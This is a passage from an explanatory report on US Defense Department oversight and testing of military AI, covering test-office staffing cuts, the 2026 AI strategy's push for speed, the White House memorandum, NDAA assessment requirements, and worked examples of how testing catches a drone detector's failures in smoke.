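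The number of programs on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Their warning is a judgment rather than a count of faulty weapons, and it comes from the office that lost the posts, but they know what they no longer have time to check.

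A second, much smaller office guides the department's responsible use of AI. It had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The armed services and agencies have to apply the office's guidance themselves, but the vacancies leave them fewer people to ask for help. GAO recommended that the Pentagon's chief AI officer address the staffing needs and define who does what in the forum where officials resolve such problems.

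### The 2026 strategy and memorandum

Hegseth argues in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, January 2026) that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

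For the drone, the board could presumably waive the requirement for an independent test set, since it comes from a manual that is department policy, but not operational testing that Congress has written into law. A program that wants a waiver should have to show which claim in its assurance argument the waiver would leave without evidence.

Hegseth also makes the 30-day target for adopting new AI models a main criterion for buying them. The AI office must measure how fast it deploys systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. The strategy doesn't specifically require it to measure error rates, although a good measure of mission impact would include them.

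The White House gave assurance more prominence in its June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not mention explainability. Its definition of robustness covers performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, so testing the drone only in clear air wouldn't be enough. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

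In the memorandum, the White House told named officials, including the defense secretary and the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency, to write a joint assurance strategy and standard test methods. It didn't say who would apply them to a particular system or reject one that failed. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore only partly right to object that the memorandum doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it.

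### What the defence acts require

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year. Section 1533 of the 2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), orders a department-wide team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, documentation, test procedures and how often to validate models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. These are the main deadlines:

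| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that lead on each kind of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, support military operations or other department functions, and be part of an information system whose failure or compromise could do serious harm. Maven would very likely qualify, but a drone detector used by 40 analysts would not, even if its errors could get people killed. The definition also excludes systems in development or testing that are not yet in operational use, so the compulsory assessment could come after a system is already in the field, though the team must also write guidelines for models the department is considering. Section 1533 also doesn't require explanations.

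The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December 2026, when the bill was not yet law (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). One section covers deputy directors for the operational test office, which lost its senior deputy posts in 2025. Other sections cover a repository for test data, regional test hubs and an alternative testing pathway for certain programs.

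An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee also included a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Under the reporting program, the department would track, analyse and fix faults that arose in development, testing or use, according to MeriTalk. That would help testers learn from other programs' failure points. Provisions can change or be dropped between drafts, so a team should check the enacted text before relying on either provision.

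### Speed and testing

Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also expected the cuts to the test office to save $300 million a year and remove work that the law didn't require. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network for *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office's reorganisation had let it focus on delivering useful systems quickly.

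Delay can be dangerous, as the drone example shows. Suppose smoke appears in 30% of pictures and the analysts can label only 600 of the 1,000 pictures each month by hand. Without the detector, 400 vehicles a month go unlabelled, and some of them may be launchers about to fire. With the detector and the smoke restriction, every vehicle gets a label, with about 19 errors. If retraining takes three months, waiting for it before fielding the detector would leave 1,200 vehicles unlabelled.

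But the Army can impose this restriction only because testers found that the detector fails in smoke. Without the test, the detector would have made 127 errors a month, 85 of them unnoticed. Delaying deployment by a month for testing would leave 400 pictures unlabelled once, but would prevent about 75 unnoticed errors every month afterwards. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong label is than no label, and it could be much worse for a system that helps choose targets.

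Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. They argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails learn to distrust it and stop using it. That is plausible, although over-reliance may be the bigger danger with a model that is usually right.

Much of the conflict concerns late testing. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends identifying early in development, when errors are cheapest to fix, which AI systems raise new concerns. It also recommends placing operators with developers from the start. GAO made 13 recommendations for weapons testing in general, including involving testers in planning purchases and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

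Preparation could also make the 30-day target more realistic for language models. Suppose a team has already written 100 files of intelligence reports, each in five versions, to test what changes an assistant's recommendation. Running every version 50 times takes 25,000 runs, or about 21 hours if each run takes a minute and 20 run at once. The team needs most of its time to write realistic files beforehand, and to examine the failures and decide which uses of the new model to restrict afterwards.
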